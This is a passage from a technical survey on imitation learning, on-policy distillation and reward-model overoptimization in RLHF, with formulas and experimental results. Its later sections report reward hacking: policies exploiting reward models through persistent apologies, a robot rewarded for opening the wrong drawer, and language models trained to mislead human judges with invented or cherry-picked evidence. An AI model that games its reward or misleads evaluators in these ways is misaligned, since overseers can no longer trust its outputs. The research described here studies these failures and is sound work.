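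The proof uses the first deviation again. Since the learner and a deterministic expert pass through the same states until they disagree, the probability that a run contains at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. A low probability on the expert's runs therefore carries over to the learner's own runs at no extra cost. Let $R$ be the range of the total reward, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner could end up with. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

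$$\text{reward lost} \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound does not depend on the length of the task. With a million candidate policies, 1,400 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner loses at most about a tenth of the range, whether the task takes 20 steps or 20,000.

If each step has its own reward, $R$ grows in proportion to $T$, so the loss grows linearly, as it does with DAgger. This fits the invented example. If the same number of 40-step demonstrations gives half the slip rate of 20-step ones, the expected number of bad steps rises from 2.0 to 3.8 instead of 7.2. Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the expert cannot improve on linear growth in general, even when the expert recovers easily.

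The bound does not depend on $T$ only if the set of candidate policies does not grow with $T$. A neural network that uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, meets this condition. If the learner needs a separate rule for every step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$, and the quadratic growth returns when there are rewards at every step. That case explains an apparent conflict with *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), which proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert. DAgger still helps when each step needs its own rule, provided the expert can recover quickly from a mistake.

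In experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, Foster and colleagues found that the learner did not lose a larger share of the reward when the task was longer. Performance did get worse with length when the learner had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the sequences grew.

These guarantees depend on *realisability*, the assumption that the learner's model can represent the expert's policy exactly. If even the best available policy errs at rate $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states, standard behaviour cloning can again lose an amount proportional to $RT\varepsilon$. This may well happen when a small student learns from a large teacher. A robot with continuous controls has a related problem because it never copies a movement exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when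 Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the robot's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested how realisability, meaning whether the learner can represent the expert, affects imitation in language models. They used reinforcement learning to turn a base model into an expert, then trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate it. The copies could represent the expert because it was trained from the same base model. On an arithmetic puzzle and two collections of mathematics problems, fine-tuning on the expert's texts matched the expert's accuracy, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When the demonstrations came from a much stronger model of a different family, fine-tuning fell well short of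 that model.

Querying the expert can help a learner that cannot represent the expert's policy, for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but any first action is easy to correct at the second step. A learner with fixed demonstrations has to imitate the pattern, while one that can ask the expert what to do after its own first action only needs to learn the correction.

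In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into an algorithm called OVI. The learner only has to represent how much reward the expert would go on to collect after each action, which can be much simpler than the expert's choices. They prove that, in general, this works only if the learner can query the expert. In simulated control tasks, OVI did better than both behaviour cloning and DAgger, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. But OVI, too, relies on what the expert would do in the states the learner reaches.

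### A noisy expert

Developers often distil from a teacher with the same architecture as the student. Realisability should then hold, and yet there are reports of on-policy distillation beating fine-tuning in this setting too. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, offer an explanation for those reports, although Zhang, Gai and colleagues saw no such advantage in their own experiments. On this account, the teacher is a noisy version of the expert that the student should match. If $\pi^*$ is the correct expert, the student sees only

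$$\pi^*_\eta(a\mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a\mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a\mid s),$$

where $\eta$ is the noise rate and $\nu$ is the distribution of the noisy actions. At each step, the teacher follows the correct expert with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws from $\nu$.

In a fixed demonstration, each noisy action also changes the state for every later step. To learn what the correct expert does at step 31, the student may need demonstrations that reached step 31 without a noisy action. At a noise rate of 0.2, about one demonstration in 1,000 does so, and about one in a million gets through 62 steps without one.

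When the teacher labels the student's own rollouts, a noisy answer spoils one label and leaves the next state unchanged. The noise therefore doesn't accumulate. Let $\Delta$ be the acceptable gap between the student and the correct expert, and suppose the student knows $\eta$ and $\nu$. Up to constant factors, the number of demonstrations or rounds of queries that suffices is

$$n_{\text{fixed}} \approx \frac{\log|\Pi|}{\Delta\,(1-\eta)^{T+2}}, \qquad n_{\text{queries}} \approx \frac{T^2\log|\Pi|}{\Delta^2(1-\eta)^2}.$$

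The first formula requires a mild condition on the noise, which always holds when the correct expert is deterministic. Sriraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method using fixed demonstrations can avoid the exponential growth. At a noise rate of 0.2, doubling the task from 31 to 62 steps multiplies the value of the first formula by about 1,000 and that of the second by four. This is consistent with the theorem of Foster and colleagues, which implies that behaviour cloning can copy the noisy teacher efficiently, because the difficulty is in doing better than that teacher.

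Sriraman and colleagues tested the theory on a task in which a small transformer adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes down each running total. They trained an expert to near-perfect accuracy, then corrupted it at a noise rate of 0.2 to make the teacher. They also made errors permanent, so once a running total was wrong, the teacher's later answers were random digits. Only about 0.3% of the teacher's solutions stayed correct throughout.

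Fine-tuning on the noisy solutions failed, as the theory predicts. Standard on-policy distillation also failed, with forward or reverse KL, even after more than a million queries. Only the variants that Sriraman and colleagues call NAIL reached perfect accuracy. In NAIL, the student generates rollouts by always choosing its most probable token, instead of sampling from its probabilities as in standard on-policy distillation.

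This probably mattered so much because, at a correct prefix, the noisy teacher gives the right digit a probability of about 83% and each wrong digit about 3%. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would make no errors if it always took the most probable digit, but would make an error at about one step in six if it sampled its tokens. After the first error, the teacher would be useless for the rest of that rollout.

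The second experiment used GSM-8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters. The student was a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, and it scored 9.09% before training. To add noise, Sriraman and colleagues raised the teacher's sampling temperature from 1 to 4, which made its probabilities more even. This cut the accuracy of the teacher's solutions from 59.89% to zero.

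With the teacher at temperature 1, all the methods that used the student's rollouts did much better than fine-tuning, and those with forward KL reached roughly 40%. At temperature 4, fine-tuning and standard on-policy distillation both scored zero, while NAIL with reverse KL rose above the student's starting accuracy. The paper's main text and appendix conflict on whether NAIL with forward KL also did.

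A high temperature is less harmful than most noise because it never changes which token the teacher ranks first, so the teacher's probabilities still contain its knowledge at any sensible prefix. The experiment shows that a student can learn from a teacher whose own solutions are all wrong, as long as the teacher still ranks the right next token first.

### Errors that depend on the state

The theorem uses one noise rate for all states, so it does not address a learned teacher whose errors grow outside its training data.

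Another result in the paper covers a deterministic expert and a student that does not know the noise. Let $\alpha$ be an upper limit on the noise rate and $\rho$ the highest probability that the noise gives to any one token. The student can still learn efficiently if $\alpha(1+\rho) < 1$. The correct token has a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ and a wrong token at most $\alpha\rho$, so the condition ensures that the teacher's most likely token is the correct one. Scattered errors do little harm by this standard. If 80% of the teacher's answers are noise, spread evenly over ten tokens, the correct token still has at least 20% and each wrong one at most 8%.

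Errors that favour one wrong token are much worse. In the earlier example about the order of 3 modulo 1000, the teacher gave the wrong token the highest probability, so more queries at that prefix would only measure this mistake more precisely. The teacher that tended to end at the student's own wrong answer probably made many such errors.

The modular-addition experiment is closer than the theorem to the case of a teacher that fails outside its training data. The teacher was good on correct prefixes but could only guess on all others. Its noise rate still counts as constant because Sriraman and colleagues define even the correct expert as guessing at random after an error. Even with the noise rate set to zero, on-policy distillation with forward KL stayed near chance, because the student's sampled errors kept leading it to prefixes where the teacher guessed. The student learned fastest when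 fine-tuned on the teacher's solutions, which contained no errors at that noise rate.

This reverses the usual ranking of the two approaches. When the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, it is better to query the expert on the states the learner reaches. Otherwise, the learner should stay close to the expert's own states, which NAIL achieved by removing the randomness from the rollouts. That worked because the student's most probable token was usually right once it had learned the early steps. If that token were wrong, the rollouts would still produce bad prefixes for both the student and the teacher.

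### An expert who sees more than the learner

Imitation can also fail when the expert makes no errors, if the expert acts on information the learner lacks. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates this with an agent in the middle of a corridor. The goal is equally likely to be at either end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. The learner can see only a short distance, so in the middle of the corridor it sees the expert go left in half of the examples and right in the rest. The best imitation is to choose left or right at random at every step.

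If each end is ten squares away and the learner can see one square ahead, this random walk takes 81 steps on average before the learner sees either end. A sensible searcher would pick a direction, see the end after nine steps and turn round if the goal was not there. The expert never demonstrates this because it never needs to search. DAgger would not help either, because the expert's labels on the learner's states would still depend on where the goal is.

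The loss that remains has a simple form. Let $z$ be what the learner can see, $r$ the expert's extra information and $q_r$ the expert's distribution over actions given both. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that, under forward KL, the best possible student copies the average $\bar q = \sum_r P(r\mid z)\,q_r$. The loss is then still

$$\sum_r P(r\mid z)\,D(q_r\,\|\,\bar q),$$

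which is above zero whenever the expert's action depends on $r$. In the middle of the corridor it equals $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however long the training lasts.

The gap closes if the learner's observations reveal what the expert knows. According to *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024), imitating such an expert works when the history of observations determines the underlying state. This may be why DAgger did well in Super Mario Bros., where the planner had access to the game's internal state but the learner's view of the screen showed most of what mattered. Experts with extra information are common in robotics, partly because reinforcement learning without that information can be worse. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) notes that in some studies it failed to learn to walk at all.

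The same problem occurs in self-distillation of language models, where the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt. In *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), the student answers questions about a whole image, while the teacher gets only the part that contains the answer. Since the teacher never has to look for that part, its answers cannot teach the student when or where to look. After distillation, the student called its image tools less often.

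Even when a student's scores improve, it is unclear how much of the teacher's extra information reaches it. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, compared teachers that saw a worked solution to each mathematics problem with teachers that saw only the problem. Those that saw only the problem often did as well or better. The largest gains came when the teacher reasoned at length before answering and the student did not, whether or not the teacher had seen the solution.

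## What happens when a policy is trained against a learned reward model?

A policy trained against a reward model can reach unfamiliar states by mistake, as an imitation learner does, but also because the reward model scores them highly. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model of human preferences.

### From comparisons to a policy

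Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, set out the standard recipe. A rater sees a prompt $x$ with two answers and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons assumes that every answer has a reward $r$, and that the probability of preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)]}}.$$

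Raters choose the better answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3.

The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, $\hat r(x,y)$. Its training loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point below. The loss has no term for answers that no rater compared, so their scores depend entirely on how the network generalises.

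The policy then trains to maximise the average score minus a penalty, $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the policy it started as. The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer scores 1 point above another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Training can therefore make an answer common even if the starting policy almost never wrote it and no rater ever saw one like it. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, point out that the exponential magnifies errors wherever the score is high, which is one way a small average error can lead to large regret.

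A simpler way to use a reward model is *best-of-n* sampling, which does not change the policy's parameters. The policy generates $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

### A gold model in place of people

Measuring how far a reward model's score differs from the true score requires true scores for a very large number of answers, and human raters are too expensive for that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, whose score they defined as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept back a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter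 language model against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the gold score to zero at the start. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

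Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ for each method and each proxy, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ is the strength of the effect that later reverses it.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a divergence of 6.25, and the gold score there is 1.25. Gao and colleagues calculate the divergence of best-of-$n$ as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak corresponds to $n \approx 1{,}400$. Choosing among ten answers raises the gold score by 0.90. Increasing $n$ to 1,400 adds another 0.35, and increasing it further to 60,000 lowers the score by 0.09. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

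Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement and the same decline, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimisation under the two methods. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

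The gold score declined less with larger proxies. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was almost the same for proxies of every size, while $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced the decline. However, four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave no higher gold score than a single pass, whereas one pass over 8,000 gave a much higher score.

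Policy size mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both.

On a single prompt the pattern is much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy choosing among ten answers picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 answers, it picked one about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which scored 0.55, above the sponge, so the gold model evidently scores riddles imperfectly. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its labels, and Gao and colleagues note that it does not measure any gap between the labels and what people want.

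### What later experiments confirmed and changed

RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern recurring in practice, where the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

The decline also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

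Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the height of the peak. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the limit on the KL divergence, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, and $p$ the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In their model, the true reward can rise by at most

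$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Moving further from the starting policy therefore stops helping once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$. More data helps very slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.41.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers from a fixed policy, and nobody has yet tested the rule by training a policy.

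The proof suggests why real reward models fail. Its ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons, and an answer that appears in none of them gets the average. Optimising harder against this proxy never lowers the expected true reward, which levels off. A neural network offers no such guarantee, because it can give an unfamiliar answer a very high score for superficially resembling good ones.

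### Why the true score falls

The reward model may already be wrong about the kind of answers that raters compared, which held-out comparisons can reveal. The reward model that Huang and colleagues used agreed with the recorded preference in 72.3% of 1,024 test pairs from a public dataset, though some of the disagreement was probably label noise. Such an error can cause a decline without any change in coverage, as in the earlier example of the assistant whose proxy overvalued extra pages.

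Or the model may be roughly right about those answers and wrong about the new ones that the policy comes to write. Gao and colleagues think this extrapolation is the main cause of the decline they saw. As noted earlier, independent normal noise alone would never make the gold score fall, but a systematic error in the original region could also do so. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and training data. If so, errors on ordinary answers at least help to predict the later decline.

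Training the policy to get high scores adds to both problems. To isolate this effect, one needs to compare the policy with a second one that is trained on a different reward but moves equally far from the same starting point.

Huang and colleagues describe a case in which all of these may have combined. A reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy came to apologise persistently, and training collapsed. A preference for apologies may do little harm among ordinary answers, where an apology often accompanies a correction, but it makes the scores badly wrong for answers that contain little else. Such answers would be rare if training did not reward them. Huang and colleagues give no measurements for this case, so we can only guess how much each cause contributed.

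They sorted answers by hand into those that exploit a reward model and normal ones, then compared the policy's internal activations. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploitative answers, 0.75 among normal ones and 0.45 between the two groups. This fits the idea that training had moved the policy into a separate region, though repeated wording could produce the same result.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

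A robot experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of search. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the upper drawer stood partly open. The main reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight camera frames and an instruction. In control runs, the reward was the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task. Every run started from the same policy and lasted 5,040 episodes.

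Before training, the robot completed its task of opening the middle drawer in 17.2% of 512 test episodes. In another 14.1%, it opened the upper drawer further instead. The table gives the changes after training in percentage points, with 95% intervals of roughly ±3 to 5 points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a second learned reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
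| Simulator's record of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames (explained below) | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The policies trained on Robometer ended about as far from the starting policy, in KL divergence, as those trained on rewards that did not increase wrong-drawer failures, so distance does not explain the difference. The untrained robot already opened the wrong drawer in one episode out of seven, and training on the learned reward made this mistake more common.

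The formula for the best policy explains how. Let $c$ be a type of outcome, such as a success or a wrong-drawer failure, and $p(c)$ its probability. As the penalty $\beta$ comes down from a very high value, so that optimisation is still weak, $p(c)$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[\hat r],$$

where both averages are over the starting policy's episodes. An outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all episodes was 0.32. The remaining failures, in which the robot mostly made little progress, must therefore have averaged about 0.18. Training replaced these with successes and wrong-drawer failures at similar rates, even though Robometer scored successes slightly higher.

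Ordinary accuracy tests miss the problem. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, when the failure involved the wrong drawer. These failures had little effect on the overall figure because they made up only about 17% of all failures, and Robometer recognised the others over 90% of the time. A developer looking for the rise-and-fall curve that Gao and colleagues measured would also have missed the problem, because the success rate was still rising.

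Success can also fall under stronger optimisation. In a restricted version of the drawer task, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to the policy. One algorithm settled on the inputs with the highest scores, wrong-drawer failures became dominant, and success fell.

Luo, Xu and colleagues also used the rule to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The untrained policy chose a cube by its position, so it sometimes stacked the decoy instead of the target, and applying the rule meant comparing the scores for the two kinds of stack. In one layout, Robometer gave decoy stacks an average of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The researchers predicted that decoy stacks would increase there but not in two other layouts. Training raised them from 20% to 69% in the first layout and cut them from 18% to zero in the others.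 The rule was correct in all nine studies across the two tasks, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. Using the rule requires one round of test episodes in which a person or a simulator labels the type of failure, so somebody has to think of the failure first.

The effect carried over to a physical robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on Robometer and 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's record.

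The fix in the last row of the table removes what Robometer was wrongly rewarding. After each episode, the simulator puts every object that the instruction does not mention back in its original place and renders the frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames, in which a wrongly opened drawer looks as it did at the start. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of the trials on the physical arm. The method needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset the scene.

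### When people are the judges

Human approval can fail as a signal too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter language models against automatic stand-ins for human approval, then asked people to judge the results. One model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Its reward came from either a model of human judgements on such arguments or a model of general preferences between chatbot answers. The other model wrote programs. The researchers rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

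The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes. After the models were trained, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers, although correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write less readable programs that still passed the judges' tests.

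These results now need qualification. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to a few hundred. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models were not given any of the story. Wen and colleagues replied that limiting the information was a deliberate and realistic design choice, but their paper does not mention it.

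Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full text, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the restored text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern, in which the score rose while accuracy fell, did not return. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but perhaps not all of the original result. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which about 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut short.

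The human measurements still suggest that people become worse at spotting errors when a model has been trained on a signal that rewards persuasion and is computed without access to the facts. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. The reward model in the question-answering experiment was not given the story, so it could not distinguish true claims about the story from false ones, and this fault existed before the policy began to change.

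A language model used as a judge can also accept fluent mistakes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small policies on arithmetic word problems with other language models as judges. In one answer, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strong judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored this answer 0.82 and accepted it. After training plateaued, that judge accepted 47–54% of wrong answers, and the other judges accepted 76–99%.

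## Does a language-model teacher become less reliable on its student's text?

A language-model teacher scores every token, not only the finished answer, so its guidance can be good at the start of an answer and bad by the end. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from competition mathematics, where a program can check the final answers.

### From a rollout to an update

One round of on-policy distillation goes as follows:

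1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer $y$, sampling one token at a time.
2. The teacher processes the same text in a single pass. It writes nothing, but at each position it gives the probability it would have assigned to the student's token.
3. The training program computes each token's teacher advantage, $A_t$, from the two models' probabilities and adjusts the student's parameters accordingly.
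4. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The quantity to minimise is the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over whole answers:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid y_{<t})}\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\sum_t A_t\right].$$

Here $p$ is the student, $q$ the teacher and $y_{<t}$ the text before token $t$. The *sequence-level* version credits each token with its own advantage plus those of all later tokens, which is strictly correct because each token affects which prefixes come next. The more common *token-level* version uses only the token's own advantage.

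Take the earlier example in which the student has just made a mistake. It gives "Wait" 1% and "so" 99%, while the teacher gives each 50%. If the student writes "so", the advantage is $\log(0.5/0.99) \approx -0.68$, and training makes "so" less likely. If it writes "Wait", the advantage is $\log 50 \approx +3.91$, but that happens only once in a hundred rollouts. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, derive the average push on a token's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. For token $v$ it is

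$$p(v)\,\bigl[A(v) - \bar A\bigr],$$

where $\bar A$ is the average advantage over the student's own choices. For "Wait" this gives $0.01 \times (3.91 + 0.64) \approx 0.045$. Had the student given "Wait" 30%, the push would have been 0.18, about four times as strong, although the two models would have disagreed less. On-policy distillation therefore mostly strengthens things the student already does some of the time. A correction that the student almost never writes may take many rounds to become common, even if the teacher is right.

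### Handing the teacher a student's text

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, had a teacher finish a student's partial answers, as in the experiment with the 85 solutions. The problems came from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The student had 1.5 billion parameters and the teacher had 32 billion. The longer the student's text, the less often the teacher reached the right answer. The teacher's confidence, measured as the probability of its most likely next token, also fell. It stayed more confident on its own text, and its confidence jumped as soon as it took over from the student.

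The test was run on the student's text before and after distillation. In the fitted curves, the teacher's accuracy starts at about 70% in both cases. After 14,000 tokens of student text, it falls to about 48% for the original student and about 31% for the distilled one. If this difference is real, training on the teacher's signal moved the student towards prefixes on which the teacher was less accurate, which would be a Goodhart effect as well as distribution shift. But the comparison uses only two snapshots of the student. Answers still unfinished after 14,000 tokens also tend to be ones that have gone wrong, and training may have changed which answers ran that long.

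Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, took student answers longer than 16,000 tokens, cut each one at several points and compared the accuracy of the teacher's and student's continuations from each point. The teacher's lead shrank from 37 percentage points after 1,000 tokens to 2 points after 16,000. Some of this decline is unavoidable, since a better model has less left to change late in an answer.

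Length is probably not the cause in itself. In the experiment with the 85 solutions, the teacher's accuracy fell on wrong solutions but held up on right ones. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across four collections of mathematics problems. Its self-distillation teacher had extra information, such as a reference solution, but still did worse the more of a wrong solution it had to continue. Results in *O²PD* (2026) also point to the quality of the text. A student that solved 73.8% of problems alone did better the more of the teacher's text it started from, while the teacher, which solved 85.8% alone, did worse the more of the student's text it had to continue.

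A large share of training can take place at such points. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* reports that 61% of training tokens came from wrong answers. For 53% of those tokens, the teacher would reach the right answer less than a fifth of the time if it continued from that point. That is about a third of all training tokens, though it includes problems that were too hard for the teacher regardless of the student's text.

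A teacher can guide a student less well on unfamiliar text, even when a capable model wrote that text. Liao and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and varied which model wrote the prefixes. The student learned best from prefixes written by the teacher itself and less well from those written by larger or stronger models. But on search and on questions that require combining several facts, their teachers stayed reliable on the student's text, and ordinary on-policy distillation worked well.

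Armandpour and colleagues report the result that fits least well with all this. They asked whether the teacher's signal would make the student more likely to succeed, not whether the teacher could finish the answer itself. At points where a student's answers branch, they sampled many continuations to estimate how often the student succeeds after each possible next token. They used these success rates to compute the ideal update, then compared its direction with that of the distillation update. The comparison gives a score of 1 if the directions agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

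With two small Qwen3 students and eight teacher set-ups, the scores were higher on wrong answers than on right ones. For the smaller student on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the scores averaged 0.044 on wrong answers and 0.011 on right ones. Case studies on AIME problems showed the same pattern.

The two kinds of test can both be right. When an answer is going well, the student has little to gain, and the teacher's disagreements are often about style, such as "four" instead of "4". When an answer is going badly, the teacher only has to be better than the student to help. From the last cut in the experiment with the 85 solutions, the teacher succeeded 29% of the time and the student 10%, so the teacher's guidance can be an improvement even when it would usually lead to a wrong answer. But all the average scores that Armandpour and colleagues report are close to zero, so most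 of the teacher's signal had little to do with correctness on either kind of answer.

A teacher that is only slightly better than its student may not improve it if nearly all of the training text is wrong. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 904 problems that it often or always failed. None of their set-ups improved its accuracy on AIME, and most lowered it. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the test had only 30 problems, and three runs of one set-up gave changes of −20.0, −6.7 and 0 points. A fault in the training program is unlikely to explain the result, since the same program raised a weaker student's accuracy on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%.

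### The argument from a flat teacher

Liu and colleagues explain the decline as a loss of signal. Suppose the teacher is so unsure that it gives every one of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. The advantage is then

$$A_t = -\log V - \log p(y_t\mid y_{<t}),$$

which depends only on the student. The teacher no longer favours any token over another, so it cannot correct anything. This step is exact.

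They add that the student's existing habits would then reinforce themselves, but the formula implies the reverse, because the tokens the student favours most have the lowest advantages. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and a completely flat teacher gives each a third. The advantages are −0.88, +1.20 and +1.20, so training evens out the student's choices and would make it forget what it knew.

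The theory is weaker for real teachers, whose distributions are only partly flat. Liu and colleagues' bound is meant to show that the signal shrinks steadily as the teacher's uncertainty grows. Its proof assumes that the teacher never gives a token a probability below $1/V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, which is true only of a perfectly flat teacher. A teacher can spread its probability over a hundred reasonable tokens and still give an absurd one almost none. If the student writes that token, it still gets a strong correction.

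They also argue that the decline reinforces itself, because a weaker signal lets the student drift and the drift weakens the signal further. The argument is a sketch that assumes drift weakens the signal and an uncorrected student keeps drifting. The fitted curves from before and after distillation are consistent with it.

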